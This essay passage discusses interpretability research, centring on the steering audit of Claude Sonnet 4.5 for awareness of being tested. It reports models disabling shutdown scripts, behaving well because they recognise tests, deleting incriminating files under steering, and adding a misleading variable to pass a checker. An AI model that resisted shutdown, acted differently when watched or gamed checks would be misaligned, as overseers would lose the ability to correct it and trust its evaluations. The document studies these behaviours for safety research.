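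Feedback comes from proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems in future ones. If the aim is to stop models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team warns that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

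The team learned the value of such tasks from its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a smaller error affected what SAEs could do. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on new kinds of data, and this was mostly wrong. SAEs were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place, but the team decided that this strength didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

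It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied. They had explained the behaviour well enough to predict a new case without examining any activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite this instruction.

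### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to the team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0% because the model recognised the tests and deliberately behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

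The figures match those in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, but Anthropic interpreted them more cautiously. The main test had 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The unsteered model never did, and over 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

The researchers then steered away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. Steering away from each vector made the model mention tests less often. In some cases it also made the model misbehave. The misbehavior rate was at most 8–9% of scenarios, and for most vectors it was 1–5% or zero.

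Two other tests gave smaller effects:

| Test | Unsteered model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions in the main test, which suggests that the effect didn't come from disturbing the activations in general. This control is weaker for the vectors from prompt pairs. The random features were as long as the other SAE features, but the vectors from prompt pairs varied in length, so some of them may have disturbed the activations more.

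The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, each from only 100 scenarios, and the researchers had tuned the steering strengths to produce large effects. If every vector had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, at least one would reach 8% about half the time. Even the original 0% is uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 3% would show no misbehavior in 100 scenarios about one time in twenty.

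Google DeepMind's team concluded that the tests were measuring awareness of being tested, not alignment. The sabotage results don't fit this conclusion well. Sonnet 4.5's responses described all of those scenarios as tests, yet suppressing such remarks led to sabotage in only a few percent of cases, compared with over 40% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The model could still have recognised the tests without mentioning them. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for part of the good behaviour and that the model had also improved in other ways. It also didn't think the results required deliberate deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

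### What the 8% means

The audit doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. Steering can put a model in a state that never arises naturally, and the researchers chose the steering strength by its effects on behaviour, not by how much the activations differ between tests and real use. Subtracting the vector could therefore have pushed the model well past its state in real use.

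The vectors may also have contained something besides awareness of tests. If one was partly a direction for ethical behaviour, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour whether or not the model thought it was in a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud about whether it should, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic suggests the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or damaged its reasoning.

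Readings from unsteered runs avoid these problems. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the SAE features predicted which responses were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. They explain at most a small part of why the model behaved well in one run and badly in another.

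The audit gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust a score of zero, because the model's good behaviour in the main test depended partly on something that these vectors disturbed and random features didn't. Anthropic could justify its recommendation to build more realistic tests without knowing the mechanism. But it could not estimate from steering alone how the model would behave in real use.

### Later audits

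Changing the training data is an alternative to steering. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled the test scenarios. It left such prompts out for Opus 4.5 and removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged the model to talk about being tested. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

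Anthropic continued to use steering in its audits in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, it computed three vectors from automatically written pairs of prompts, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. It also derived the comparison vectors from pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, which made them a better control. It again steered at about the highest strength that didn't produce strange outputs. Steering made an early version of the model somewhat more willing to help people misuse it, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with steering, the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below the rates of two earlier models without steering.

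Steering had similar effects on Claude Opus 4.6, and Zvi Mowshowitz discusses two interpretations of them in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test. Researchers could check whether the same readout is high for genuine attempts at misuse from ordinary use. If it is, suppressing the readout removes a safeguard that also works outside tests.

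By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

### The case for understanding

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by working backwards from their uses. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that a rule requiring work to produce useful results within ten years would have discouraged them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. It argues only that too many interpretability researchers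 already prefer such research, so the next researcher would do more good on other work.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the post with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, Venice's glassmakers were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. A year later, Galileo built a better one and showed the Venetian Senate how to spot distant ships with it. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to answer old questions about what thinking is. A reader pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to learn something about the major scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text.

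The story supports practical work as well, because Galileo's telescope depended on lenses that craftsmen had perfected for people with poor eyesight. Curiosity and practical aims also both played a part in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering, told the Google DeepMind team that the work began with curiosity about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a discovery at the end, but not much help in making one. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so a team aiming only to suppress those remarks might have stopped too early.

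Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more urgently for understanding in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. If AGI arrives in two years, such a tool will come too late, so people who agree on its value can still disagree about whether to work on it now.

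In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), Yogesh objects to combining the two goals in one research programme. A method that uses a model's internals takes extra work but has to compete with simpler methods that ignore them. Researchers then keep whatever improves the metric and stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. Yogesh argues that the resulting work is slower than plain engineering and still isn't science.

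Google DeepMind's team has a partial answer, because it allows proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. In one study that the team cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. But they also gave those researchers some of the training data, which included obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions were little more than a good text search and didn't require understanding the model. Yogesh's worry is justified whenever a task has shortcuts like this.

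Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text. The part that writes the text is itself a language model. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool might describe things that aren't there.

In the audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool of this kind on a run in which someone had told the model not to use macros. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used=True". The tool described this as a trick to mislead an automatic checker, although the model had not written anything like this. Anthropic didn't test whether any such reasoning affected what the model did. In another run, the tool reported that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, but SAE features showed no sign of this. Anthropic was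 inclined to trust the tool because it gave similar reports at many tokens. This is weak evidence, because a tool that guessed from context would also give similar reports. Researchers could learn more by testing the tool on models whose hidden reasoning they already know. If its reports were accurate there, it could be a useful monitor even though nobody can trace how it works.

### Whether anyone can explain a complex system

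In their AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott expect low-level explanation to fail. They compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, which scientists don't study molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work with perhaps only a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model.

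Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the research has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the components it found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put less money into such work and more into representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

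The argument from size assumes that an explanation has to reproduce everything the model can do, but an explanation of how a model adds numbers can leave out how it stores facts about geography. The short account of InceptionV1's curve detectors was enough to build a working copy of them. Meteorologists don't follow molecules, but they have equations for how pressure, temperature and wind affect one another, which predict weather that nobody has seen before. The comparison with meteorology therefore supports explaining models at a higher level, not doing without explanations.

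Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument is that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Google DeepMind's team partly agrees. It thinks that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on those rules. But representation engineering has the same problem, because a steering vector is also a summary, and one that works on average can still backfire on many inputs. Researchers have to look for exceptions to know what a model will do in unusual cases, whether they start from circuits or from directions.

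### Guiding what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to control training. Goodfire's business is developing interpretability tools, and it announced a new round of investment in February 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants to see what the model would learn from each example before training on it, and to choose which parts it learns. In Goodfire's example, training on many maths solutions written in the style of a pirate improves the model's maths, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire measures how closely each SAE feature aligns with the change that training would make. The developer can then ask for the improvement in maths without the change in style.

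Deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this, and its guiding principle is not to fight the training process. It concedes that a developer could also solve the pirate problem with better data, for example by pairing pirate and ordinary solutions to the same problems. The proposal should therefore be compared with simple baselines, as steering should.

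Goodfire measures progress by whether its tools make training produce the intended result. This tests control, and a developer could pass the test using features whose labels are partly wrong.

Training may also make the tools unreliable. If developers reward a model for low scores on a probe that detects made-up answers, it may learn to evade the probe while still making things up. To prevent this, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training can change what the model writes but not how the copy represents a given text. Goodfire reports that this method reduced made-up answers over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

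The same risk applies to Amodei's plan to keep interpretability as an independent test of finished models, since a tool that shaped the training is no longer independent. Goodfire suggests using faster tools such as SAEs during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. But it admits that both kinds may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent things, so training that makes one kind unreliable could make the other unreliable too. It calls all solutions to this problem hypothetical so far.

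### What different tasks need

How much understanding a task needs depends mainly on whether someone can check the result directly.

| Task | What it needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a customer-service bot polite | A working lever | Read its replies to new customers and measure side effects |
| Find out whether a good test score depends on recognising the test | A lever, with matched controls | See whether the score changes more than with control vectors |
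| Flag made-up answers during use | A reliable readout | Compare flagged and unflagged answers with the facts |
| Find out why a model keeps giving a wrong answer | A readout that points to a cause | Correct the cause and see whether the error stops |
| Teach maths without pirate talk | A readout during training, and a lever | Test the trained model on both |
| Establish that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested | An account that predicts new cases | Only indirectly, by testing its predictions in cases that people can check |

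For tasks that require only control of the model, the pragmatic approach is right, and prompting will often be enough. One commenter asked whether Anthropic could steer the released Sonnet 4.5 towards believing it is always being tested. Whether that is a good idea depends on its effects, including how often the model would accuse real customers of testing it.

Understanding what a network is doing can be useful even without a way to steer it. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The training data contained the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had been rewarded for writing 48 and had apparently memorised it. The fault had to be fixed in the training data, because steering the model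 away from 48 would only have hidden it.

The case for deep understanding is strongest in situations that haven't been tested. The commenter who invoked Newton and Darwin wants research that, if it works, lets people know in advance that it has worked. Success on proxy tasks can't give them that knowledge by itself. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by making a model begin its answer with "My secret plan is", but another commenter expects this to stop working as models get better at noticing such tricks. An explanation of a current model may not apply to its successors either, so researchers would need to check it again for each new model.

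For Sonnet 4.5, an adequate account would have included which features of a situation make the model behave well and whether real situations have them too. Researchers could have used it to predict which new, realistic scenarios the unsteered model would misbehave in, and then run those scenarios to check.
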